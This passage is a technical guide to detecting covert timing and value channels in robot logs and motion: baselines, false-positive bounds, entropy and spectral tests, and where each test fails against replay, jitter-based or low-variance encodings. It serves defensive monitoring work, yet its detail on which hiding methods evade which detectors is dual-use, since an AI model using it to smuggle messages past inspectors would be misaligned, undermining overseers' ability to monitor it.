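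Abecidan and colleagues measured the effect on photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different camera. Detectors trained and tested on photographs from the same user had error rates of 1 to 3 per cent. Training them instead on photographs from elsewhere, which matched the final JPEG compression but not the earlier processing, raised the error rate by 37 percentage points for the Sony camera, 30 for the Nikon and 45 for the Canon. The Canon detector was then barely better than guessing, which has an error rate of 50 per cent. The method of hiding messages was the same throughout, so the change in the covers caused the increase.

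Training on a mixture of eight sources reduced the added error to 14 points for the Sony and 7 for the Nikon, but it was still 36 for the Canon. A varied baseline therefore helps, but it may not cover the case being tested.

The researchers' method could also help with contaminated baselines. It learns the processing from 500 unlabelled photographs of the kind under suspicion, then applies that processing to clean raw images to make new training data. Even when all 500 photographs carried messages, the added error was only 9 points for the Sony and 6 for the Nikon, although it was 24 for the Canon. Someone inspecting a robot could try something similar by adjusting a simulator's friction, delays and sensor noise to match the suspect recordings, then running it with trusted random draws. But the image method relied on parts of each photograph that the message was unlikely to change, which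 the researchers could choose because they knew how the messages were hidden. An inspector facing an unknown encoding would have to guess which parts of the motion were safe to use.

On a robot, several ordinary changes could cause a mismatch:

- **Task and payload:** a heavy tray can make the arm sag and accelerate more slowly than an empty one.
- **Temperature:** grease thins as a gearbox warms up, so the first hour of a shift may differ from the rest.
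- **Wear:** worn gears have more slack, which shows up when a joint changes direction.
- **Firmware:** an update can change how the controller smooths commands or rounds timestamps, altering every recording from that night on.

The inspector should compare recordings made under the same conditions, such as those of a cold arm carrying a full tray. It also helps to treat resting, reaching and carrying separately. Lamshöft's simulated sender similarly used a model of the plant's steady and changing phases to decide when a reading could hide data. In his tests on industrial network traffic, the same hiding method was statistically undetectable in one environment and obvious to the eye in another. A detection rate measured on one robot may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another robot model.

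Sometimes no baseline matches, for instance on the first day after a firmware update. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* suggests that it may be best to detect the mismatch and refuse to decide. For the tray robot, this would mean holding back the day's recordings until the inspector has a new baseline. Releasing them untested would give a sender an obvious time to transmit.

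The inspector also has to divide the baseline into one set for fitting the residual model and any classifiers, a second for setting the threshold, and a third for checking the false-positive rate. The inspector should split the data by robot and by day. If individual windows are shuffled instead, windows recorded a minute apart could land in different sets, and the false-positive rate could look too low because the test had learned that day's light or floor conditions. To find out how the test works on a new robot, the inspector has to keep at least one robot out of the first two sets.

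### How many baseline windows are enough

Suppose the inspector runs the finished test on *n* independent baseline windows and gets no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is about 1 per cent with 300 windows and about 0.1 per cent with 3,000. An eight-hour shift contains 480 one-minute windows, so if the windows were independent, a shift without alarms would give a bound of about 0.6 per cent, or three false alarms a shift. The true rate could be far lower. If one of the *n* windows gives a false alarm, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

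The bound applies only if the inspector chose the scoring method beforehand. If an inspector tries 20 scoring methods on the same windows and keeps one that raised no alarms, that method may have raised none just by chance.

Overlapping windows add less information than the same number of non-overlapping ones. If a new one-minute window starts every second, an hour yields about 3,500 windows, but neighbouring ones share 59 of their 60 seconds. The hour contains at most 60 windows that do not overlap.

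Windows that don't overlap can also be correlated, because conditions such as a warm gearbox or a slippery floor last longer than a minute. The inspector can measure how far apart windows must be for their scores to be roughly uncorrelated, then count only one window per interval of that length. If the interval is ten minutes, an eight-hour shift provides roughly 48 independent windows instead of 480, and the bound rises from 0.6 to 6 per cent.

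Some conditions last all day, so windows from the same day may not be independent. Ten shifts without an alarm contain 4,800 one-minute windows, which would give an upper bound of about 0.06 per cent on the false alarm rate if the windows were independent. But if false alarms come only on unusually hot days, when most windows trigger one, the sample is really ten days, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of days that cause false alarms. Similarly, recordings from one robot, however long, are a sample of one for judging how the test will behave on other robots.

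## Timing tests: shape, regularity and entropy

A timing test examines a list of the intervals between successive events. In a computer network, the events are packets. On a robot, they could be grasps, footsteps, the start and end of pauses, arrivals at waypoints (points along a planned route) or messages from a sensor. For the tray-carrying robot, the inspector might list how long it rests at each bench and compare those times with the rest times in the baseline.

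A control loop that runs at a fixed rate gives a sender little timing to vary. The robot's logger writes an entry every 10 milliseconds whatever the arm is doing, so the only thing that changes is the jitter, the small error in when each entry arrives. A tampered logger could hide a message in that jitter, but the receiver would need timestamps much finer than 10 milliseconds to read it.

The log also makes the timing of other events less precise. If the gripper closes between two entries, the log first shows it closed at the later one. This rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 2.9 milliseconds to each event time, and a camera at 30 frames a second adds about 9.6 milliseconds. These errors matter because one of the tests below can fail when event times are off by a single millisecond.

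### Five ways to score a list of intervals

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two distributions. Let *S*₁(*x*) be the share of intervals in the window that are no longer than *x*, and *S*₂(*x*) the same share in the baseline. The score is the largest gap between the two:

*D* = max |*S*₁(*x*) − *S*₂(*x*)|

Suppose the robot's ordinary pauses are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds, so a quarter of them are shorter than 0.8 seconds. The robot then switches to the two-pause code, with equal numbers of 0.8-second and 1.0-second pauses. None of these are shorter than 0.8 seconds, so the gap just below that point is 0.25. The gap is no larger at any other pause length, so *D* is 0.25. Shuffling the pauses would not change *D*, which makes this a shape test.

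Faber credits Serdar Cabuk and colleagues with two other scores. Their regularity score measures whether the spread of the intervals changes over time. The inspector divides the window into sets of, say, 100 intervals and finds the standard deviation σ*ᵢ* of each set. Then

regularity = standard deviation of |σ*ᵢ* − σ*ⱼ*| / σ*ᵢ*, over all pairs with *i* < *j*

A low score is suspicious because the spread of ordinary traffic changes between busy and quiet spells, while an encoding that never changes keeps it steady. But a single very even set can raise the score enough to make a window that carries a message look ordinary. For example, if three sets have standard deviations of 2, 4 and 1 seconds, the score is 0.25. If the second set's standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the score jumps to 4.8.

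The other score, ε-similarity, measures how tightly the intervals bunch together. The inspector sorts them from shortest to longest, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, and counts the share of neighbours for which

|*P*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ₊₁| / *P*ᵢ < ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. A code with a few fixed delays produces long runs of nearly equal values and a high score. On a robot, a coarse clock can have the same effect. If the log times 2,000 ordinary pauses between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds to the nearest 10 milliseconds, there are only 41 possible values, so at least 98 per cent of neighbours are identical. The two-pause code would score 99.95 per cent, which leaves little room for a threshold.

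First-order entropy measures how evenly the intervals fill a set of bins:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the window's intervals in bin *i*. The inspector sets the bin edges so that every bin holds an equal share of the baseline, which makes the bins narrow where intervals are common and wide where they are rare. A clean window then fills the bins fairly evenly and scores high. With a perfect clock, the two-pause code fills only two bins and scores 1 bit. This is another shape test.

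The fifth measure, corrected conditional entropy, is a regularity test. It estimates how uncertain the next interval is for someone who has seen the previous ones. Let *H*(*m*) be the entropy of patterns of *m* consecutive bins, calculated with the same formula. The uncertainty that the last interval in a pattern adds is

CE(*m*) = *H*(*m*) − *H*(*m* − 1)

In a short recording this figure is misleading for long patterns. If a pattern occurs only once, whatever came next looks perfectly predictable, simply because there is no second case to compare it with. The corrected version therefore adds a penalty:

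CCE(*m*) = CE(*m*) + perc(*m*) × *H*(1)

where perc(*m*) is the share of patterns of length *m* that occur only once. The inspector calculates this for increasing values of *m* and keeps the smallest result.

### Corrected conditional entropy by hand

Here are two invented runs of 11 pauses, with only two bins, short (S) and long (L):

- Repeating: S S L L S S L L S S L
- Irregular: S S S L S L L L S S S

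The calculation uses the patterns that start at each of the first eight pauses, so that every pattern length has eight examples.

| Pattern length *m* | Repeating: *H*(*m*) | Repeating: perc(*m*) | Repeating: CCE(*m*) | Irregular: *H*(*m*) | Irregular: perc(*m*) | Irregular: CCE(*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
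| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first eight pauses in each run are four short and four long, so *H*(1) is 1 bit for both runs. Each of the four possible pairs occurs twice, so *H*(2) is 2 bits for both runs, and so the second pause in a pair adds 1 bit.

The runs differ from length three onwards. The repeating run has only four different triples, each of which occurs twice, so its entropy stays at 2 bits. The third pause adds nothing because anyone who has seen the first two can predict it. The irregular run has eight different triples, so the third pause still adds 1 bit.

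At length four, the irregular run again has eight different patterns. CE(4) falls to zero only because the run is too short for any pattern to recur, and the penalty brings the score back up to 1. The final scores are 0 for the repeating run and 1 for the irregular one, although their first-order entropies are the same.

In practice the test uses more bins and far more intervals. With five equally filled bins, the maximum score is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Ordinary behaviour usually scores in the middle, since each interval depends partly on the ones before. A score could point to a message if it is very low, meaning that the intervals repeat too predictably, or very high, meaning that the usual links between neighbouring intervals have disappeared.

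### Three network channels, four tests

Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, introduced the two entropy tests to this field and compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the regularity score. They used three network channels, all of which have plausible equivalents on a robot:

- The on-off channel sends a packet in a time slot for a 1 and stays silent for a 0. A robot could move a tray in a given minute or leave it where it is.
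- The replay channel starts with a recording of ordinary delays and divides them into a short half and a long half. It sends a 0 by repeating a random delay from the short half and a 1 by repeating one from the long half. A policy could do this with yesterday's pauses.
- JitterBug is a device hidden in a keyboard. It holds back each keystroke by up to 20 milliseconds, so that the gap between keystrokes encodes a bit. A tampered motor controller could delay commands in the same way.

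Each sample contained 2,000 delays. The researchers ran every test on 100 clean samples and 100 message-carrying samples per channel, with cutoffs chosen to flag 1 per cent of the clean samples. The on-off and replay channels used web traffic as cover, and JitterBug used traffic from remote-login (SSH) sessions. The table shows the percentage of message-carrying samples that each test detected.

| Test | Type | On-off | Replay | JitterBug |
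|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Shape | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Regularity score | Regularity | 49 | 4 | 2 |
| First-order entropy (65,536 bins) | Shape | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Corrected conditional entropy (5 bins) | Regularity | 100 | 100 | 4 |

The on-off channel is easy to detect because it changes both the distribution and the order of delays. The regularity test still missed half of the channel's samples. The channel was as regular as the test's designers expected, but the scores for clean traffic varied so much that only a very low cutoff could keep false positives at 1 per cent.

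Replay uses only real delays, so it barely changes their distribution, and both shape tests gave nearly the same scores for clean and message-carrying samples. But the message determines the order of the delays, which disrupts the dependence between neighbouring ones. Average corrected conditional entropy rose from 1.96 bits in clean samples to 2.22 in message-carrying ones, close to the maximum of 2.32.

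JitterBug, by contrast, keeps the typist's rhythm and lengthens the average gap only from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds. Gianvecchio and Wang's later journal version, *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, gives 32, 88, 160 and 305 milliseconds as typical edges for the five bins. A delay of at most 20 milliseconds seldom moves a gap into the next bin, so the sequence of bins hardly changes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also misses JitterBug, because the changes are small and scattered along the whole distribution, and the test measures only the largest difference between two distributions. First-order entropy uses thousands of narrow bins and adds up all the small changes.

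An inspector who doesn't know the encoding would therefore need at least one shape test and one regularity test. Even that may not be enough, since the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the regularity score together would have missed nearly all the replay and JitterBug samples.

### How far to trust the perfect scores

The 2007 paper's entropy cutoff for JitterBug, 21.20 or lower, cannot be right. Clean samples averaged 19.42 with a standard deviation of 1.86, so that cutoff would flag most of them rather than 1 per cent. The journal version gives a cutoff of 8.84, well below a clean average of 10.66, so the earlier figure is probably a misprint.

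The entropy scores also differ between the versions. A sample of 2,000 delays can fill at most 2,000 bins, so its first-order entropy cannot exceed log₂ 2,000, or about 10.97 bits. The 2007 averages exceed this limit, unlike the journal's. Anyone reproducing the test should use only the journal's figures.

The reported detection rates still hold after this correction, but they come from small samples. One false positive in 100 samples gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 4.7 per cent on the false-positive rate. Similarly, a test that detects all 100 message-carrying samples could have a true detection rate as low as 97 per cent. In the journal version, Gianvecchio and Wang set the cutoffs on separate training data, and the false-positive rates on new samples ranged from 0 to 3 per cent.

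The journal version also adds a model-based channel, which fits a curve to recent traffic, draws its delays from it and refits the curve every 100 packets. Corrected conditional entropy detected 95 per cent of these samples and first-order entropy 55 per cent, while the other two tests detected 3 per cent or less. The scores moved in the opposite direction from before. The delays filled the bins slightly more evenly than real traffic does, and because the curve stayed fixed for 100 packets at a time, one short delay followed another too predictably.

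In both cases, the researchers knew which channel they were testing and put the cutoff on the correct side. An inspector who doesn't know would need an upper and a lower cutoff for each of the two entropy scores. If each of the four cutoffs flags 1 per cent of clean windows, together they could flag up to 4 per cent. To stay at 1 per cent overall, the inspector would have to make each cutoff stricter, which would lower the detection rates.

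### Results with real traffic and jitter

Faber tested 18 detection methods on eight channels, using ten weekdays of SSH and encrypted web (HTTPS) traffic from Delft University of Technology. Faber set the cutoffs using only each day's ordinary traffic, again with a target of 1 per cent false positives, because an inspector would not know the encoding in advance. Faber then shifted the timing of each packet by a random amount, with a standard deviation between 1 and 5 milliseconds, to imitate network jitter.

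Any jitter reduced the detection rate of first-order entropy to zero. For example, a code might use two delays, 10 and 20 milliseconds. Without jitter, all the intervals fall into two bins. With 1 millisecond of jitter, they spread over many of the narrow bins around those two values, and the entropy rises to about the level of clean traffic. The score depends only on how evenly the intervals are divided among the bins, not on which bins they fall in.

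Relative entropy, a related measure, detected this code much better. It is the sum of *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *g*(*x*)] over all bins, where *p* is the share of the window's intervals in a bin and *g* is the share of the baseline's. Intervals in bins where the baseline has few raise the score even if jitter has spread them out, so the test detected most versions of the two-delay code. It was somewhat less accurate when the delays were short enough to overlap with ordinary ones.

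The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the regularity score and ε-similarity also depended on the size of the jitter relative to the delays in the code. Five milliseconds of jitter did more damage to codes built on 10-millisecond delays than to those built on longer ones. Corrected conditional entropy was barely affected, because its five bins are so wide that a few milliseconds rarely matter.

Rank-based tests also tolerated jitter. The Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon test, for example, pools the intervals from two consecutive blocks of a recording, ranks them and checks whether one block tends to have longer intervals than the other. Many codes produce blocks that are more alike than those in real traffic, where intervals drift from block to block.

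Faber rated a method as good for a channel only if it detected at least half of the messages, with no more than 20 per cent false positives, at every jitter level and for every version of the channel. "Mixed" means that the method met this standard in only some conditions. This is a low standard, since an inspector could hardly investigate one in every five clean windows. For each of the three channels that Gianvecchio and Wang used in 2007, the table gives the HTTPS rating first and the SSH rating second.

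| Test | On-off | Replay | JitterBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Mixed / mixed | Poor / poor | Mixed / poor |
| Regularity score | Poor / mixed | Poor / poor | Poor / poor |
| ε-similarity | Good / mixed | Poor / poor | Poor / poor |
| First-order entropy | Mixed / mixed | Poor / poor | Poor / poor |
| Corrected conditional entropy | Poor / mixed | Poor / poor | Poor / good |
| Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon | Poor / mixed | Poor / good | Poor / poor |

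No method earned a good rating on all eight channels, for either kind of traffic. Corrected conditional entropy reversed its 2007 results, failing on replay and succeeding on JitterBug over SSH. The JitterBug result may be due to faster traffic. On eight of the ten days, the average delay in Delft's SSH traffic was between 0.10 and 0.33 seconds, compared with 1.264 seconds in the earlier work. The five bins were therefore probably narrower, so a small added delay could push more intervals into a neighbouring bin. The replay result is harder to explain, but some of Delft's clean traffic may already have scored close to the maximum, which would set the upper cutoff too high for shuffled delays to exceed.

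First-order entropy detected JitterBug perfectly in 2007 but did poorly in Delft's data, even without jitter. Gianvecchio and Wang mention that JitterBug sets its delays to whole milliseconds, which could leave a detectable pattern when the network adds little delay. Their monitoring machine was only four network hops away, with a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds. The perfect score may therefore have depended partly on an unusually clean recording, but that would not explain why the test failed in Delft's jitter-free data.

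Another of the 18 methods failed because it relied on most clean intervals being near the average, with a code's intervals on either side. In Delft's HTTPS traffic, most intervals were under 10 milliseconds, but a few very long ones pulled the average far above that. Clean samples therefore got the highest possible score, so the cutoff ended up at the maximum and the test never flagged anything. Robot pauses could have a similar distribution, with many short rests and a few long waits for a person to move out of the way.

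In *Weaknesses of Popular and Recent Covert Channel Detection Methods and a Remedy*, Zillien and Wendzel (2023) found that small changes to a simple timing channel could defeat or seriously weaken several established detectors. These included ε-similarity and compressibility, which measures how much a compression program can shorten a list of intervals.

*Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels* (Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby, 2017) examines which measurements help separate ten timing channels from real internet traffic. The most useful measurements included compressibility, the number of peaks in the distribution of intervals, and the number of packets. But the packet count may have helped because of the experiment's design, since the median clean recording had 23 packets and the median message-carrying one had 1,774. That difference need not exist on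 a robot, where the work determines how many events there are.

They also tried methods that look for unusual recordings without learning from examples of messages. Density-based methods, which flag a recording if few others resemble it, did little better than chance because ordinary traffic was so varied that recordings with messages did not stand out. Compressibility and peak counts were more useful when combined as inputs to trained classifiers.

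### Applying the tests to a robot

All these detection rates come from network traffic, and researchers do not appear to have published comparable trials on robot event times. The same formulas work for robots, but the detection rates may differ, depending on how often the robot produces events, how precisely their times are recorded and how much the robot's ordinary behaviour varies.

If the tray robot produces one event every 5 seconds, a window of 2,000 intervals takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. An eight-hour shift would contain two complete windows and most of a third. The next table gives the recording time for other events at assumed rates. The last column gives the time needed to record the 300 alarm-free windows that support a false-positive rate below about 1 per cent.

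| Event | Assumed rate | 700 intervals | 2,000 intervals | 300 windows of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor message | 100 a second | 7 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Footstep | 2 a second | 6 minutes | 17 minutes | 83 hours |
| Waypoint arrival | 1 every 5 seconds | 58 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes | 833 hours |
| Grasp | 1 a minute | 11 hours 40 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes | 10,000 hours |

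Collecting the baseline would take 833 hours for waypoint arrivals, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. For grasps, it would take 1,250 shifts, and the arm's gears might need replacing by then. A fleet of identical robots could collect the data faster, but the inspector would then have to check that their ordinary timing was similar.

The table has a 700-interval column because some tests need less data. When Gianvecchio and Wang varied the sample size, corrected conditional entropy detected nearly all on-off and replay samples with more than 700 delays. First-order entropy could detect the on-off channel with 500 delays, but had difficulty detecting JitterBug with fewer than about 1,600. For the model-based channel, the detection rate of corrected conditional entropy fell from 100 per cent with 2,200 delays to 27 per cent with 500.

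These samples carried a message from beginning to end, but a robot might send something short and stop. At one bit per interval, a 256-bit encryption key takes 256 intervals, or about 21 minutes at one event every 5 seconds. That fills roughly an eighth of a 2,000-interval window. If the other pauses are ordinary, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov score for the two-pause code falls from 0.25 to about 0.03, which is no more than chance could produce in a window of that size. A 256-interval window that happened to line up with the message would still score 0.25, so the inspector may want to test several window lengths, although each extra length adds chances for a false alarm.

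The choice of tests also depends on timing precision. Rounding event times to the joint log's 10 milliseconds introduces errors whose size falls in the middle of the range of jitter that Faber tested. First-order entropy with 65,536 bins is therefore a poor choice for events from this log. Wider bins would make the test less sensitive to rounding, but also to delays of a few milliseconds from a tampered controller. The inspector needs a recorder that timestamps events directly, with a much finer clock, to look for such short delays. Corrected conditional entropy and rank tests are better suited to this log, and relative entropy may work if the code's delays are well separated.

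How well the tests can separate a message from ordinary behaviour depends on how much the robot's normal timing varies. In the 2007 web traffic, clean samples had an average Kolmogorov-Smirnov score of 0.18, and the cutoff was 0.35. With 2,000 independent delays, random variation alone would produce an average of only about 0.02, so the traffic's distribution was clearly changing from sample to sample. If the tray robot's pauses changed as much, the test would miss the two-pause code, which scored 0.25. A robot that repeats one job under steady conditions should vary less, so an inspector could set a much lower cutoff.

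Corrected conditional entropy can detect replayed pauses only if ordinary pauses depend on each other. The tray robot's pauses may well do so, for example if a long wait at one crowded bench is usually followed by a long wait at the next. Replaying the pauses in a random order would destroy that pattern and raise the score. Gianvecchio and Wang note that if the delays are independent and the message is suitably encrypted, no practical test could detect the replay channel.

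To check this before relying on the test, an inspector can calculate corrected conditional entropy for clean windows, then shuffle the intervals and calculate it again. If the two sets of scores overlap, the test cannot reliably detect replay on that robot, however long the recording. The same check can help choose the number of bins. Gianvecchio and Wang chose five after finding that the scores of real and shuffled web traffic did not overlap when they used five to eight bins.

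## Steganalysis of movement values

A sender can also hide a message in recorded values such as joint angles, speeds and motor torques. Most methods for finding small changes in values come from image steganalysis. Researchers have recently tried similar methods on human motion data but do not appear to have published tests on robots. The robot figures below are therefore calculations unless they come from a named experiment.

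### How steganalysts examine an image

Software that hides a message in a photograph typically changes the brightness of some pixels by one step out of 256. The scene varies far more than that, so steganalysts first remove it by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and subtracting the prediction. The residual is mostly camera noise and fine texture, plus any message. They then round the residuals to a few levels, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and count how often each combination of levels occurs in adjacent pixels. With five levels and groups of four pixels, there are 5⁴, or 625, combinations. Finally, they train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to use these counts to distinguish clean images from message-carrying ones.

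Steganalysts count combinations of residuals because one hidden change affects several of them, and the same is true in a joint log. Suppose a joint is turning steadily and its log, in hundredths of a degree, reads 4100, 4104, 4108, 4112, 4116, 4120. If the inspector predicts each reading by averaging the ones before and after it, every residual is zero. If a sender raises 4112 to 4113, the residual there becomes 1 and the residuals on either side become −0.5. Encoder noise can leave the same pattern, so the inspector has to check whether the pattern occurs more often than in the baseline.

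A fixed set of counts can miss some encodings entirely. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) tests the spatial rich model, a widely used collection of residual counts, on seven methods of hiding one image inside another. On one set of photographs, the model's scores ranged from 0.97 for the method that was easiest to detect to 0.52 for the hardest, where guessing scores about 0.5. Two neural networks scored at least 0.98 on all seven, so even the hardest method left traces that the fixed counts missed.

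Other detectors use simpler measurements. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) proposes splitting an image into statistically independent components and describing each by its mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. A similar method might suit a robot arm, whose joints usually move together, but nobody appears to have tried it.

### The likelihood ratio and the cover model

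The ideal test described earlier, which divides the two probabilities of a recording, is called the likelihood-ratio test. In logarithms, for a recording *x*, it is

log Λ = log *p*₁(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*)

where *p*₁ gives the probability of the recording if it carries a message and *p*₀ gives its probability if it does not. The formula for *p*₀ is called the cover model. Nobody has a complete cover model for photographs, which is why steganalysts rely on residual counts and classifiers.

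Even a small error in the cover model can mislead the test. Suppose the residuals of a joint angle normally follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 degrees, and a certain message would raise that to 0.12. For a residual of *x* degrees,

log Λ = 15.28*x*² − 0.1823

and the inspector adds up the results for all the readings. Over 10,000 independent readings, or 100 seconds of the joint log, a clean recording scores about −295 on average, which is strong evidence against a message. But if wear in the gearbox has raised the normal standard deviation to 0.11 degrees, a clean recording scores about +25. Taken at face value, that is a ratio of more than ten billion to one in favour of a message that does not exist.

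Policy noise is unusual because an inspector can know its cover model exactly. If the inspector has a trusted copy of the policy and can recover the random draws, those draws should be independent and follow a standard normal distribution, regardless of the robot's load or wear. The inspector still needs *p*₁, the distribution when a message is present, which depends on the encoding.

*MoSign* (Che, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a virtual-reality user with an anonymous avatar prove their identity to a chosen person through a signature hidden in the avatar's movements. The tester here is the verifier, who has the key and knows which 63 bits to expect. In unsigned motion, each bit has a 50% chance of matching.

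Suppose the verifier is set for a 90 per cent bit match rate in signed motion. Each match then adds log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the score, and each mismatch subtracts log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. A two-second window with 57 matches and 6 mismatches scores about 24, well above the acceptance threshold of 9.2. An inspector without the key does not know which bits to expect, so they cannot count matches.

### From pixels to joints, speeds and torques

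An inspector can predict a joint reading from the readings just before and after it, from the other joints' readings at the same instant, or from readings at the same moment in other runs of the job. The inspector can also use the policy or a dynamics model to predict it.

| Stream | Ways to predict the ordinary value | When a message may stand out | Innocent causes of a residual |
|---|---|---|---|
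| Joint angle | Adjacent readings, the policy or a dynamics model | At rest, when a clean encoder often repeats the same reading | Slack in the gears; sag under a load |
| Velocity | The commanded velocity, adjusted for the motor's usual response | In steady movement, when the commands hardly change | Wheel slip; errors from calculating speed from position |
| Torque | The torque needed to move the arm's mass, hold it against gravity and overcome friction | In repeated movements with the same load | An unfamiliar tray weight; friction that changes with temperature |

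Whether a joint is moving or at rest matters most when a message is hidden in the last digit of its angle. An encrypted message makes those digits look random, but they also look random in a clean log when the joint is moving quickly. When the joint is at rest, the last digit in a clean log may repeat hundreds of times in a row. An inspector could therefore learn more from a few seconds when the robot is holding still at a bench than from a long movement between benches.

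Calculating speeds from angles can create patterns that look suspicious. If one angle reading is too high, the calculated speed just before it is too high and the speed just after it is too low. Independent errors in the angles therefore give neighbouring speed errors a correlation of −0.5, even without a message. Subtracting the average of the two adjacent readings from each reading gives neighbouring residuals a correlation of about −0.67. The inspector should process the baseline in the same way and compare against that result, not against a correlation of zero.

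Calculating speed from successive angle readings also magnifies small errors. At a hundred readings a second, independent angle errors of 0.01 degrees become speed errors of about 1.4 degrees a second.

### Testing the distribution of single values

Early image detectors often targeted one known hiding scheme, as *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The same approach is a reasonable start for robots, because researchers have published only a few schemes and the likely traces of each are known.

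The simplest approach is to test the shape of the residuals' distribution, for example with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or by comparing standard deviations. This works well when a message adds noise to the output of a controller that normally has none. Chang and colleagues, in their real-robot trial, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the velocity commands of robots with a base speed of 0.5 metres a second. An inspector with the logged commands and a copy of the controller would see residuals of that size where there should be none.

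A shape test should find nothing in the watermark that Amir and colleagues designed, because each keyed draw has the ordinary distribution. One possible exception is that their published procedure divides the keyed sequence by its own measured standard deviation. The complete sequence therefore has a standard deviation of exactly 1, whereas that of a thousand independent draws would typically differ from 1 by about 2 per cent. An inspector would have to test exactly that sequence to notice this, and a designer could prevent it by dividing by a fixed number instead.

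### Testing how values depend on earlier ones

Autocorrelation measures how closely a series resembles a delayed copy of itself. For residuals *e*ₖ with an average of zero, the autocorrelation at a delay of *h* steps is

*r*(*h*) = Σ *e*ₖ*e*ₖ₊ₕ / Σ *e*ₖ²

For *N* independent draws, *r*(*h*) varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. A policy running at 50 steps a second makes 500 draws in ten seconds, so the standard deviation is about 0.045.

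The keyed noise that Chang and colleagues used for their simulated arm would fail this test. It occupied the band from 0.5 to 5 hertz, and with a perfect filter its autocorrelation at a delay of one step would be about 0.93, which is about 20 standard deviations from zero after ten seconds. Even counting how often neighbouring residuals have the same sign would reveal it, because they would match about 88 per cent of the time instead of 50.

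A more cautious sender might leave most of the noise alone, so that a keyed signal between 2 and 7 hertz contributes only a tenth of its variance. The autocorrelation at a delay of one step is then about 0.08, less than two standard deviations from zero. The signal also changes the autocorrelation at longer delays, but only slightly at each. Measuring power by frequency can combine these small effects.

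### Testing power by frequency band

The Fourier transform converts a series of draws into its power at evenly spaced frequencies. Ten seconds of noise sampled at 50 hertz gives about 250 power values, called ordinates, one every 0.1 hertz up to 25 hertz. In white noise, where the draws are independent, average power is the same at every frequency, but individual ordinates vary widely.

Suppose the inspector looks at a band that covers 20 per cent of the ordinates. Chang and colleagues used a band of this relative width in Discovery, their simulated navigation task. The band should contain about 20 per cent of the power, with a standard deviation of

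√(0.2 × 0.8 / 251) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. If a sender moves a tenth of the noise variance into the band, the remaining nine-tenths still put 20 per cent of their own power there. The band's share becomes

0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%

This is about 3.2 standard deviations above normal. White noise would produce a share of 28 per cent or more in only one or two windows per thousand, but a threshold set there would miss about half the windows with a message. If the inspector lowered the threshold to 26 per cent, the test would flag about 1 per cent of clean windows and nearly three-quarters of those with a message.

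Detecting a fainter message takes a much longer recording. If the sender moves only 3 per cent of the variance, the band's share rises to 22.4 per cent. That increase is less than a third of the previous one. Because the standard deviation falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the recording time, the inspector would need about 110 seconds to reach the same 3.2 standard deviations.

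For white noise and a known band, this test is close to the ideal likelihood-ratio test. Let *A* be the total power inside the band and *B* the total power outside it, both measured relative to the average white-noise ordinate. When a tenth of the variance has moved into the band, the log-likelihood ratio is approximately 0.29*A* − 0.11*B*, plus a constant, so it rises with extra power inside the band and with missing power outside it.

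In practice, the inspector does not know which band the sender uses. The inspector could divide the spectrum into five equal bands and test each one, but that gives five chances of a false alarm. If the sender's band is split equally between two neighbouring test bands, the share in each rises only to 23 per cent, or about 1.2 standard deviations above normal. Overlapping test bands would fit the message better but add still more chances of a false alarm.

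A sender who hides the message in a smaller share of the noise also makes it harder to read. Chang and colleagues added meaningless noise to the robot's actions in Discovery until the message accounted for about 8 per cent of the total noise variance. With the right key and 12 seconds of video per message, decoding accuracy fell from 100 to 24.5 per cent, while guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The sender could repeat the message to compensate, but this would give the inspector more data.

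### When the inspector has only video

The calculations so far assume that the inspector has recovered the policy's random draws. In footage, the noise from these draws is mixed with the robot's deliberate movement, which may be much stronger.

If the policy noise in the footage has a total power of 1, the 20 per cent band contains 0.20 without a message and 0.28 with one. Carrying trays adds an average of 2.0 to the same band, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between windows. The message therefore raises the average from 2.20 to 2.28, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The inspector would need roughly 250 independent ten-second windows, or 42 minutes, to be as confident as with ten seconds of recovered draws.

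Those 42 minutes would be enough only if the average power of the ordinary movement stayed the same. A 4 per cent increase would raise the total as much as the message does, and a heavier tray or faster schedule could easily cause that. A longer recording would not help the inspector tell the two apart. It would help to compare windows in which the robot does the same task, and to focus on moments when it moves little in the suspect band.

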